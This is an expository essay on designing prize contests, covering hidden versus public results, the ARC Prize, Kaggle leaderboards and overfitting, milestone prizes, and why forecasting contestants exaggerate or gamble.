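If the sponsor instead says nothing until the end and divides the money among all who succeed, a team that fails in the first month doesn't know how its rival did. There is a one-in-six chance that the rival succeeded. In that case the goal is certainly possible, and another month's work has an even chance of earning half the prize, so the work is worth $25,000. There is a five-in-six chance that the rival failed, in which case the work is worth $7,500, as before. The weighted average is about $10,400, so both teams carry on.

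Both changes are necessary:

| Rules | Expected prize from working a second month after failing in the first |
|---|---|
| Public, winner-take-all | $7,500 |
| Public, shared | $7,500 |
| Hidden, winner-take-all | $6,250 |
| Hidden, shared | $10,417 |

Hiding the results of a winner-take-all contest makes matters worse, because a team's rival may already have won the prize. Sharing the prize in a public contest doesn't help either, because both teams still know when nobody has succeeded.

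The hidden, shared contest raises the chance of at least one success from 37.5 to about 47 percent. It also wastes work, since a team may carry on after its rival has solved the problem. The teams spend $13,500 more on average, so a sponsor who cares about their costs as well as its own should choose this design only if a solution is worth more than $144,000.

In the full model, where time is continuous, teams in a public winner-take-all contest stop when the probability that the goal is possible falls to *c*/(*λw*), where *c* is the cost of working for a month, *λ* the rate of success per month if the goal is possible, and *w* the prize. Adding teams makes that probability fall faster, so teams quit sooner and the overall chance of success stays the same. In a hidden contest with a shared prize, adding teams can raise the overall chance of success. Halac and colleagues also consider a compromise,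 in which the sponsor stays silent until a set number of teams have succeeded. Columbia Business School's *How to Design a Winning Innovation Contest* (2014) describes another version, which starts as a public winner-take-all race and switches to silence and sharing at a date fixed in advance. The switch should come earlier when success is less likely.

The public race is still best if everyone knows that the goal is possible, because a rival's failure then gives teams no reason to doubt it. It is also best if the teams' approaches have so little in common that one team's failure is no evidence about another's chances. A sponsor with ten teams trying unrelated methods therefore has less reason to hide their results than one whose teams are all refining the same method.

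Netflix mostly used the rules of the public winner-take-all contest, although its 10 percent goal was uncertain in the way the model assumes. The leaderboard showed that nobody had reached the goal, but it also showed partial progress, which the model leaves out. A team at 7 percent that saw a rival at 9.4 percent had good reason to think that 10 was within reach, so the leaderboard probably encouraged teams for most of the contest. The progress prizes added to this encouragement because the leaders had to explain their methods. Another weakness of the public race is that one team's success ends everyone else's work. The final call addressed this by giving rivals 30 days in which they knew the goal was possible and could still win the full prize.

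### The ARC Prize

François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People can solve the puzzles without training. The third version consists of small games with no instructions.

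ARC Prize's *Competitions* page lists purses of $1 million in 2024 and 2025 and $2 million in 2026. The organisers reserved $600,000 of the 2024 purse and $700,000 of the 2025 purse for entries that scored 85 percent on private puzzles. The rest included awards that they would pay even if no entry reached that score.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | About 1,430 | 1,455 | 8,466 |
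| Entries | About 17,800 | 15,154 | 98,208 |
| Papers | 47 | 90 | 708 |
| Best prize-winning score | 53.5% (ARC-AGI-1) | 24.0% (ARC-AGI-2) | 91.25% (ARC-AGI-2), 72.56% (ARC-AGI-3) |
| Paid out | About $125,000 | At least $125,000 | Nearly $1 million |

The figures for 2025 come from the contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the organisers' lists of awards. Those for 2026 come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and cover two competitions that ran at the same time.

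Entries had to run without internet access on limited hardware, which ruled out commercial models such as GPT and Claude. In 2025 each entry could use computing that ARC Prize valued at about $50, and the winner's program cost 20 cents per puzzle. Winners also had to give their code away. In 2024 a team called MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5 percent, but gave up the $25,000 first prize to keep its method private. The 2025 rules required teams to publish their code before they learned their final scores, so no team could withhold a method after seeing how well it scored. MindsAI took third place that year under the new rule.

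The guaranteed prizes rewarded more than rank. In 2025 the best paper earned $50,000, twice the award for the top score, and judges marked papers on six criteria, only one of which was accuracy. The winning paper, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, described a very small neural network that solved about 8 percent of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A score like that would have earned $5,000 at most in the main contest. Moldovanu and Sela's argument against splitting the money doesn't apply to such a prize, because in their model all contestants compete on one kind of performance. A sponsor who also wants new ideas needs some way to reward those that don't yet score well.

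Later contestants used the published code. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents a puzzle solver that uses no neural network and scored 13.33 percent on public puzzles. Combined with the winning program of 2025, it scored 31.53 percent on the 2026 leaderboard.

In 2026 ARC Prize dropped the score threshold for the main ARC-AGI-2 prize because it was using that test for the last time. The *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* rules divided $275,000 among the eight best scores and gave a grand prize of another $275,000 to the best written account of a solution, whatever its score. Only a $150,000 bonus still required 85 percent. The ARC-AGI-3 contest kept a threshold prize of $700,000 for the first agent to score 100 percent, and offered $150,000 in guaranteed awards. Half of the guaranteed money was for teams that published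 their programs by deadlines in June and September. Tufa Labs won the June award and also finished first in the final ranking, so publishing early evidently did not make it lose the lead.

The organisers announced the results on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing alone as Fields Model, had the top ARC-AGI-2 score, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the grand prize. Four teams passed 85 percent. The rules had offered the bonus to the first team to do so, but according to Faisal all four shared it. Like the Clay institute, the organisers have sole discretion over their awards, and here they used it to pay more people. Nobody won the $700,000 for ARC-AGI-3.

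### What an unclaimed prize shows

A threshold prize can go unclaimed because the goal is impossible, the money is too small, or the rules exclude those who could reach it. The rules mattered a great deal in the ARC Prize. Weeks after the 2024 contest closed, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5 percent on a similar set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, using far more computing power than contestants were allowed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000. By December a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 percent with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The unclaimed $700,000 shows only that no contestant could reach that score with a free program on limited hardware.

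Organisers also get cheap publicity from a prize that nobody wins. The ARC Prize advertised $1 million in 2025, and its organisers could keep most of the unclaimed money for later contests. The grand prize may not have increased effort much. A team that gave itself a 1 percent chance of reaching 85 percent would have valued the $700,000 grand prize at $7,000, less than a one-in-three chance of the $25,000 award for the top score. The advertised $1 million may still have attracted teams that entered for the attention or the problem itself.

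The rise from 24 to 91 percent in a year is hard to attribute to the change in prizes, because the purse also doubled in 2026, and contestants started with the winning programs of 2025 and could download better AI models. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs attributed its gains in the ARC-AGI-3 contest partly to better underlying models. AI tools had also made entries easier to write, which may explain much of the increase in the number of entries.

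Contestants also had stronger evidence that the task was feasible. When the 2026 contest opened in March, The Decoder already described ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated, because systems outside the contest had mastered them. In Halac and colleagues' model, such news makes a team willing to work for longer. Teams that try for the ARC-AGI-3 prize in 2027 will start in a similar position, since the $700,000 carries over and they know a commercial model has scored 100 percent.

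## Kaggle: what a public leaderboard does to effort

A sponsor must also decide what contestants may learn about one another during a contest. Netflix let every team see its rivals' scores, but in Halac and colleagues' model a sponsor sometimes does better by hiding them. Kaggle, a website that has hosted machine-learning contests since 2010, is a good place to study the question because it has released records of when teams submitted entries and how each one scored. Its public leaderboard seems to make contestants work more on average and to improve the best entry slightly, though in about a fifth of contests it probably makes the best entry worse.

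### How a Kaggle competition works

The sponsor supplies data and a prediction problem. In the Heritage Health Prize, which ran from 2011 to 2013 and offered $500,000, contestants used insurance claims to predict how long patients would spend in hospital the following year. Contestants download a training set, which includes the outcomes, and a test set, which doesn't. They write a program that learns from the training set, use it to predict every outcome in the test set, and upload the predictions. Each team can submit predictions only a limited number of times a day.

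Kaggle scores each upload on one part of the test set and posts the result on the public leaderboard straight away. It also scores the upload on the rest of the test set, but keeps that score, which determines the final ranking, private until the deadline. In the Heritage Health Prize, the public part was 30 percent of the test set. Contestants don't know which rows belong to which part.

Lemus and Marshall studied 57 of these contests in *Dynamic Tournament Design* (2020; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021). On average, 894 teams competed for about $30,500 over 82 days. Teams submitted about 17 times on average, and those in the top quarter 40 times. The public ranking was a good guide to the final one. Of the 57 winners, 45 were in the public top three when the contest closed, although one was publicly ranked 54th.

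### Why feedback can help or hurt

A public leaderboard can increase or reduce effort, depending on what an attempt costs. Suppose a contestant is behind in a contest for $30,000, and the leader is equally likely to be slightly ahead or far ahead. One more attempt has a 3 percent chance of winning if the leader is slightly ahead and a 0.5 percent chance otherwise, so it is worth $900 or $150. Without a leaderboard, the contestant can't tell which, and values the attempt at the average, $525. If an attempt costs $500, the contestant makes it, but would give up after seeing on a leaderboard that the leader was far ahead. If an attempt costs $600, the contestant gives up, but would continue after seeing that the leader was only slightly ahead.

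A public leaderboard can also affect leaders, who may relax when they see a wide gap. Gross (2017), in *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development*, reviews earlier theory and finds that it mostly predicts less effort from both sides once feedback reveals a gap, although learning how productive they are may encourage strong contestants. Gross adds that feedback in a large contest can also discourage people who are doing well by revealing many equally good rivals.

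### Taking the leaderboard away

Kaggle's records also show mixed effects. Lemus and Marshall found that teams were more likely to stop submitting as they fell further behind the leader, but this tendency nearly disappeared among the top quarter of teams. When a team noticeably raised the top score, total submissions dropped by about 2 percent, but teams that eventually finished in the top ten submitted about 5 percent more.

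Every contest in the sample had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall needed a model to work out what would have happened without one. In the model, contestants enter at random times and belong to one of two types, one of which is capable of higher scores. Each submission has a random cost and takes a random amount of time, and its score is a random draw that depends on the contestant's type. After each submission, the contestant either makes another or quits for good. With a leaderboard, contestants decide knowing everyone's scores so far. Without one, they know only their own scores and stop once they have one that is good enough, as in Taylor's model.

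Lemus and Marshall estimated the costs and the spread of scores separately for each contest, using the top quarter of teams, and then simulated each contest with the leaderboard hidden. On average, submissions fell by about 21 percent and the best score by 1.7 percent, though the best score rose in about 20 percent of the contests. The stronger contestants accounted for the fall in submissions. The weaker ones may have submitted more when they couldn't see how far behind they were, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

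The leaderboard increased submissions most where each submission was expensive relative to the prize, as in the $600 example, and where strong contestants' scores varied widely. With such variation the lead changes often, so being behind is less discouraging. The model takes the number of entrants as given and leaves out what contestants learn from their scores about which methods work.

To check the result without relying on the model, Lemus and Marshall ran 44 small contests on Kaggle for 220 students at the University of Illinois. They put five students in each contest, offered a $50 gift card for the most accurate predictions, and randomly gave half of the contests a leaderboard. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 for those without. The best score was also lower without a leaderboard, by about 30 percent of the average best score.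 Similar numbers of students took part in both kinds of contest.

The effect in the experiment has the same direction as in the model but is far larger. One likely reason is that the students without a leaderboard got no feedback, so they had little reason to submit a second time, whereas the simulated contestants could still see their own scores. The experiment probably measures the value of knowing one's own score as well as that of seeing the competition.

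### Paying for the lead before the end

A leaderboard records progress as it happens, so a sponsor can pay for progress during the contest. Lemus and Marshall (2025), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, study prizes that the sponsor announces in advance but that depend on the contest's history, such as a prize for leading on a certain date or for being first to pass a milestone score. Netflix's yearly progress prizes were an example.

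Early in a contest, contestants hold back because rivals have time to overtake them. Suppose an early attempt has a 20 percent chance of taking the lead, and an early leader has a 40 percent chance of leading at the halfway point and a 10 percent chance of leading at the end. If the sponsor pays $100,000 at the end, the attempt is worth $2,000 on average. If the sponsor pays $30,000 at the halfway point and $70,000 at the end, the attempt is worth $3,800. But splitting the prize makes attempts after the halfway point worth 30 percent less, and the early work it encourages may raise the top score, which discourages contestants who would have to beat it.

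To find out which effect is larger, Lemus and Marshall modelled the ten best teams in each of the same 57 contests and simulated six ways of dividing the money. Lemus and Marshall's 2023 working paper gives these changes, compared with paying everything to the final leader:

| Prizes | Submissions, rules tailored to each contest | Best score, tailored rules (standard deviations) | Submissions, same rules for all contests |
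|---|---|---|---|
| Two, equally spaced in time | +13% | +0.017 | +13% |
| Four, equally spaced | +25% | +0.032 | +25% |
| Six, equally spaced | +31% | +0.039 | +30% |
| Two, with the best date for the first | +21% | +0.030 | +15% |
| One, for passing a milestone | +31% | +0.040 | −85% |
| Hybrid: one for a milestone, one for the final leader | +37% | +0.047 | +8% |

The best score improves very little, even where submissions rise by a third. The stronger argument for these prizes is that they save money. With the tailored hybrid, a sponsor could have gotten the same results for about $14,900 less on average, a saving of nearly half the prize.

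The tailored rules require the sponsor to know in advance how hard the problem is. A milestone that suits one contest may be trivial in another, and if it carries the only prize, nobody has a reason to continue once someone passes it. Six equally spaced prizes are much safer. A sponsor that paid 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 25 percent of the money at regular intervals would get nearly all the benefit of a schedule designed for its own contest.

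Lemus and Marshall then ran a randomised trial with 405 students in 81 groups. The students in each group competed with one another for $100 over 11 days. A third of the groups had a single final prize. Another third had $30 for the leader after nine days and $70 for the final leader, and the rest had $30 for the first student to pass a milestone and $70 for the final leader. The best predictions in the milestone groups had smaller errors than those in the single-prize groups, by about a third of the average error. Splitting the prize between day nine and the end made no significant difference. Total submissions didn't differ significantly either, but students worked earlier when there was an early prize.

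The trial's results are encouraging for milestones, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers set the milestone at the median winning score from their earlier student experiment on the same problem, whereas a sponsor with a new problem has no earlier scores to guide the choice.

### Feedback as guidance

Feedback also helps contestants improve their work. Gross studied this in 4,294 online contests for logo designs, where a typical prize was a few hundred dollars and a typical contest drew 35 designers and 115 designs. The client could rate designs from one to five stars during the contest. Gross compared designers who had seen the rating of their first design before submitting a second with designers whose first design the client rated only later:

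| Rating of first design | Chance of a better second design, rating not yet seen | Chance of a better second design, rating seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 26% | 51% |
| 2 stars | 27% | 41% |
| 3 stars | 17% | 26% |
| 4 stars | 6% | 11% |

Ratings also drove designers away, especially those rated poorly. In Gross's simulations, feedback on every design reduced participation but produced 5.5 times as many top-rated designs as no feedback. Most of the gain came from guiding designers toward better work. When feedback affected only who stayed in the contest, the number of top-rated designs barely rose.

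Gross also simulated private feedback, where designers see only their own ratings, and found that it produced more good designs than public feedback. This conflicts with Lemus and Marshall's finding that simulated contestants usually did worse when they saw only their own scores. The settings differ in many ways, and neither study observed real contests with private feedback. A sponsor can be fairly confident that showing contestants their own scores is worthwhile, but much less confident about showing them their rivals' scores.

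The timing of feedback also matters. *The Role of Feedback in Dynamic Crowdsourcing Contests* (Jiang, Huang and Beil, 2022) modelled logo contests where anyone could see how many designs had received each rating, and found that giving feedback only in the second half of a contest led to a better overall outcome than giving it throughout. Jiang and colleagues' 2016 working paper reports that the two policies produced almost the same top quality, and that either could match the top quality of a contest without feedback for two-thirds of the prize money. Late feedback, however, attracted more designers and led more of them to a five-star design. Feedback only in the first half did worse on top quality. When the prize was very large, feedback throughout did no better than no feedback on the number of participants or top designers, perhaps because a table full of high ratings put off newcomers.

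Early ratings can also narrow the range of ideas. Jiang and colleagues used image-matching software to tell revisions from new designs, and found that highly rated designers preferred to revise their earlier work, while poorly rated ones submitted less often but preferred to try something new. Competition can partly counteract this narrowing. *Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2020) found that stronger competition led designers to try original ideas instead of adjusting old ones, until competition became so heavy that they stopped taking part. A sponsor that wants variety therefore has some reason to withhold ratings until contestants have developed their own ideas.

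The research doesn't yet provide a general rule. *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Feedback in Ideation Contests*, using data from the Chinese platform Zhubajie, concludes that the best amount of feedback rises with the prize and falls with the number of contestants. The second conclusion is consistent with the worry about crowds, but the first is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' finding about large prizes.

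### Fitting the public score

Each public score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Suppose a contestant has 100 versions of a program, all truly 80 percent accurate, whose errors are unrelated. The luckiest version will score about 83 percent on a public test set of 1,000 rows, or about 81 percent on one of 10,000. Picking that version gains the contestant nothing, because its expected accuracy on new data is still 80 percent. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means fitting chance features of one data set instead of a pattern that will recur.

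A contestant can also overfit the public leaderboard deliberately. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, someone could submit 400 sets of random answers, reverse every set that scores below 50 percent, and take the majority answer to each question. The combined answers would score about 69 percent on the public leaderboard and 50 percent on the private one. At five submissions a day, this would take 80 days, about the length of an average contest.

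The private ranking protects the sponsor from rewarding such tricks, but Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that it does nothing to keep the public leaderboard accurate. They proposed changing a team's public score only when a new entry beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, so that small, lucky differences reveal nothing. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) then found a weakness in this method that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small.

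The harm has been smaller in practice than the theory suggested. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs et al. (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. In the competitions scored by accuracy, which they examined most closely, even the top tenth of entries usually lost less than a percentage point of accuracy between the public and private scores. The exceptions mostly had a small test set or a public part that differed systematically from the private part. One had a public test set of 90 rows, and another had about 4,000 rows from only seven people. Roelofs et al. suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

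Later work mostly supports them. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) examined six contests and found no substantial overfitting to the data that contestants set aside for their own checks. It suggests the leaderboard may even have helped, because contestants could tell from a drop in their public score that they had tuned a program too closely to their own data. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites research showing that overfitting is harder when a program must choose among many categories instead of two.

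Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, found that private scores typically differed from public ones by 5 to 10 percent of the range of public scores. That gap reflects chance and changes in the data as well as overfitting. Their most dramatic example is the M5 contest, in which contestants predicted Walmart's sales. Many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because this improved their public scores. The private scores covered June 2016, when sales didn't rise as they had in earlier years. Some of the public top 100 fell far, and some teams that hadn't used the multiplier rose by thousands of places. More test data from the public period would not have prevented this, because sales behaved differently in the private period.

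Overfitting remains a concern when a sponsor uses a small test set for years. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the ARC Prize's organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles by 2024, and they acknowledged this risk.

### When AI agents write the entries

Kaggle reached a million registered users in June 2017 and passed 13 million in 2023. In 2025 Bönisch and Losaria projected 30 million by the second quarter of 2026. Many users come to learn rather than compete. More than 30,000 people signed up on one day in March 2025, at the start of a free Google course on generative AI.

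AI systems can now do much of a contestant's work. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions and counts the medals they would have won. In other contests, AI already matches or beats the best people. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system scored 535 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The best human score was 498.

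The 2026 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest run with Tencent, drew 13,913 people in 5,746 teams. The team that won the $150,000 first prize in the industrial track included Kaggle's top-ranked competitor and used only one AI tool, the free web version of the DeepSeek chatbot. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *600万奖池尘埃落定，有人靠DeepSeek网页版拿下冠军*, describes nearly all the entrants as "AI native" but says research ideas still separated the best teams from the rest.

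The case for a public leaderboard is weaker when entries take less work. In Lemus and Marshall's model, the leaderboard's effect on effort depends on submissions taking work. If they took none, everyone would submit as often as possible whatever the leaderboard showed. With more submissions, the public scores would also reveal more about the test data. If all 894 teams in an average contest had agents submit five entries a day for 82 days, they would make about 367,000 submissions, compared with about 15,000 in Lemus and Marshall's sample. The evidence that overfitting is mild comes mostly from contests in which people had to write the entries themselves. Sponsors can respond with larger test sets and lower daily limits, and a lower limit should do them little harm if agents can test most ideas on the training data first.

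## Forecasting competitions: why contestants take risks to win

Luck in the scoring can also change what contestants submit. In a forecasting competition, contestants state how likely they think various events are, and the organiser ranks them by accuracy once the outcomes are known. If only the top-ranked contestant wins a prize, contestants can often improve their chances of winning by submitting forecasts they don't believe.

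Suppose ten contestants all believe an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and the most accurate forecast wins, with ties broken at random. If everyone reports 70 percent, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. A contestant who reports 100 percent while the others stay honest wins alone whenever the event happens, which is 70 percent of the time.

A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a sponsor paid each contestant $100 minus $100 times their Brier score, contestants would earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70 percent chance of happening would earn $79 on average by reporting 70 percent, and $70 by reporting 100 percent. Paying only the top-ranked contestant removes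 this incentive, because contestants no longer care how far they lose by.

Once one contestant exaggerates, the others have reason to follow. But if all ten report 100 percent, each again has a one-in-ten chance of winning, and anyone who switches to zero wins alone 30 percent of the time. The contest can settle with seven contestants reporting 100 percent and three reporting zero, because each then has a one-in-ten chance and nobody can gain by switching. All ten forecasts are badly wrong, although their average is 70 percent.

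### How much risk to take

The best amount of risk depends on the share of contestants who win. Suppose everyone's score follows the same bell curve and the top 10 percent of a large field win. A contestant who doubles the spread of their own score without changing its average raises their chance of winning from 10 to 26 percent. If 90 percent of the field win, the same change lowers their chance from 90 to 74 percent. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, showed that contestants should take more risk when fewer than half of them win and less when more than half do. Contestants therefore have reason to be cautious in a qualifying round that admits most of the field and to gamble in a final with one prize.

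Gaba and colleagues found the same reversal for correlation. Contestants should try to make their results less like their rivals' when there are few winners, and similar to them when there are many. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which being different matters more than being extreme. Three contestants must guess a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If all guess 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If the other two still guess 0.5, a contestant who guesses slightly less wins almost half the time, but one who guesses 0 wins only a quarter of the time.

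Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004) found in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* that contestants who are behind also have more reason to gamble than those who are ahead. Suppose two contestants have one question left, the leader's total Brier score is better by 0.2, and both think the event has a 70 percent chance. If the leader reports 70 percent, the follower can't catch up by reporting 100 percent, which gains at most 0.09. Reporting zero gains 0.49 if the event doesn't happen, so the follower should bet on the outcome they consider less likely. A leader who could see that forecast would copy it, since identical forecasts leave the lead unchanged. Both would then report zero for an event they think will probably happen. An organiser can prevent copying by keeping forecasts secret until the deadline.

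### Gambling instead of working

In Lazear and Rosen's tournament, doubling the spread of luck halves the incentive to work. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) let contestants choose both how hard to work and how much luck to add, and they chose too much risk and little effort. If two equal rivals both rely on luck, each still wins half the time and both avoid the work. Hvide proposes giving the highest prize to the contestant with the most moderate output, which might suit a bank but not a sponsor hoping for an exceptional result.

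Gambling looks less harmful in later models. In *Gambling in Contests* (Ryvkin and colleagues, 2022), contestants can make any fair bet with their output as long as it can't fall below zero. Allowing these bets can raise both effort and earnings. This result may differ from earlier ones because contestants have to produce output before they can bet it. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) found that when contestants choose their own risk, a winner-take-all prize produces the most effort for a wide variety of cost functions, including convex ones, which could justify several prizes in Moldovanu and Sela's model.

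All of these models assume that contestants gamble only when it benefits them. *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) tested this assumption with 192 students in Norway. Each student started a round with 100 units and could bet any of them on a lottery with a one-in-five chance of paying four times the stake (ten times in one version). Whoever ended with the most units won a cash prize. The best strategy was to bet nothing. In a group of four, a student who bet less than everyone else would win whenever the other three lost their bets, which happens 51 percent of the time.

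| Version | Average bet | Students bet zero | Students bet everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two contestants, no news of the winner | 17.8 | 63% of the time | 6% of the time |
| Four contestants, no news of the winner | 36.7 | 28% | 12% |
| Four contestants, told the winner's total | 50.5 | 20% | 30% |
| The same, with the lottery paying ten times the stake | 52.1 | 18% | 25% |

The students gambled more when they had more rivals and when they learned how much the previous winner had finished with. A public leaderboard might have a similar effect because it shows the results of successful gambles.

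### Kaggle's basketball contest

Every year Kaggle runs a contest to predict the American college basketball tournament. Contestants give a probability for each of the 2,278 possible pairings, and in the early years Kaggle scored them on the 63 games actually played. The penalty for each game was the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. A 50 percent forecast received a penalty of 0.69 whichever team won, while a 99 percent forecast received 0.01 if it was right and 4.6 if it was wrong.

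Arfa (2015), who finished 79th of 341 teams in the 2015 contest, told a conference that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had gambled by adjusting their predictions for a few games by hand. The winner's average penalty was 0.439 and the median team's was 0.489, a gap that a few lucky guesses could close. Suppose a median team had rated five games as even, but reported 99 percent for one side in each. If all five guesses were right, its penalty would fall to about 0.435, enough to win. The chance of that is one in 32, far better than the one in 341 it would have in a random draw. A single wrong guess would leave its penalty at about 0.508, worse than the median, but the team would lose no prize because a median score wins nothing.

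The statistician Andrew Landgraf gambled more systematically, and in 2017 he beat more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. He modelled both who would win each game and what his rivals were likely to submit. An interview reposted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017) describes how he simulated the games and the leaderboard 10,000 times and picked the forecasts that most often finished in the top five, the places that won prizes. Witkowski and colleagues point out that such a strategy hurts the sponsor in two ways, because the forecasts aren't the contestant's best estimates and the contestant spends time studying rivals instead of basketball.

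Landgraf's and Arfa's accounts are good evidence that contestants gamble and that gambling can work, but they don't show how common it is. The temptation has probably grown with the number of entries, which had reached 3,485 by 2026, according to *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (LaRock, 2026).

### When gambling helps the sponsor

A sponsor who wants an invention may want contestants to take risks. Suppose ten contestants' results have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a bolder approach would lower each result by 5 points on average but double the standard deviation. The best of the ten would be about 10 points better. It also helps if contestants choose different research approaches, so that they don't all fail together. An earlier version of Kim and colleagues' paper extends the case for winner-take-all prizes to sponsors who value variety in the results.

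Risk-taking works in contests for inventions because an invention is useful even if its inventor was lucky, whereas lucky guesses about basketball are of no use after the tournament. A sponsor who runs a forecasting contest to find someone to hire may end up with a gambler, and one who wants to act on individual forecasts can't trust any of them.

Contestants' risk-taking may not hurt a sponsor who needs only the average forecast. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013) modelled contestants who estimate a quantity from shared and private information. Competition leads them to exaggerate their private information, which makes the average of their forecasts more accurate than the average of honest ones. Honest forecasts all contain the shared information, so a simple average gives it too much weight, and the exaggeration helps to correct this.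 Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat the simple average in practice and can take advantage of honest reports.

### More questions, or a lottery

The simplest remedy is to ask more questions. Suppose two contestants both believe every event has a 70 percent chance, and one reports 100 percent each time while the other reports honestly. The one who exaggerates wins 70 percent of the time with one question, 15 percent with ten, and 0.3 percent with 63. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024), Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues proved that an ordinary highest-score contest is approximately honest under conditions that include contestants facing enough uncertainty about their scores and not expecting to finish far ahead of or behind a rival. In a field of hundreds, however, the winner is usually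 far ahead of most contestants, which is why the five-game gamble can improve a contestant's chance of winning even with 63 games.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly best for everyone if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. They therefore proposed a lottery. Count a contestant's points as 1 minus their Brier score. With *n* contestants and one question, each wins with probability

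1/*n* + (1/*n*) · (own points − average points of the others).

In the opening example, the contestant who reports 100 percent now wins 10.9 percent of the time if the event happens and 4.9 percent if it doesn't. That averages 9.1 percent, less than the 10 percent chance from reporting honestly. The drawback is that skill has little effect on who wins. A perfect forecaster facing nine people who are confidently wrong wins only 20 percent of the time.

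With many questions, the organiser can hold one such lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. Contestants stay honest as long as learning about one event doesn't help them predict the others. Basketball doesn't meet that condition because a low-ranked team that wins its first two games is probably better than people thought, as Arfa noted. A single lottery using each contestant's average chance over all the questions keeps them honest even when the events are related, but the result depends more on luck.

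Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, worked out how many questions these contests need. They also proposed a compromise, in which the organiser holds one lottery at the end and each contestant's chance of winning rises exponentially with their total points. Their formulas give the following numbers for a sponsor who wants to be 95 percent sure that the winner is nearly as accurate as the best contestant:

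| How the organiser picks the winner | Are contestants honest? | Questions for 100 contestants | Questions for 1,000 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Not necessarily (the figures assume they are) | 1,520 | 1,981 |
| One lottery per question | Yes | 444,000 | 5.6 million |
| One exponential lottery at the end | Within one percentage point | 166,000 | 212,000 |

These numbers are enough to guarantee the result, but a real contest might need far fewer. "Nearly as accurate" is a loose standard, though. If the best contestant knew every true probability, a winner who was off by 32 percentage points on every question would still meet it.

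Separate lotteries need so many questions because a perfect forecaster among 100 contestants wins each lottery at most 2 percent of the time, while each of the others wins about 1 percent. With such a small advantage, the forecaster needs many lotteries to reliably win more of them than the luckiest of the 99 rivals. The exponential lottery needs far fewer questions for a large field, but it would be almost useless for a basketball tournament. With the settings used for the table and 63 games, a perfect forecaster would be only 17 percent more likely to win than someone who was confidently wrong about every game.

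### Scoring against the best forecasters

Organisers don't like to pick winners by lottery, and Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no significant competition that has used either method. They propose a score meant to remove luck. Suppose an event has a 5 percent chance, a contestant says 6 percent, and the event happens. The ordinary score compares the forecast with the outcome, so it penalises a nearly perfect forecast. WOMAC, short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", compares the forecast with the average forecast of the most accurate contestants, which might be 4 percent. To calculate that average, it leaves out the contestant's own forecasts and judges the others' accuracy on the remaining questions.

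Srinivasan and colleagues proved that, under fairly broad assumptions, honest forecasting would be an equilibrium if the organiser could score forecasts against the true probabilities. They also proved that the best forecaster is more likely to win when the organiser scores against something less noisy. They did not prove that WOMAC itself makes contestants honest, and they gave no formula for the number of questions it needs.

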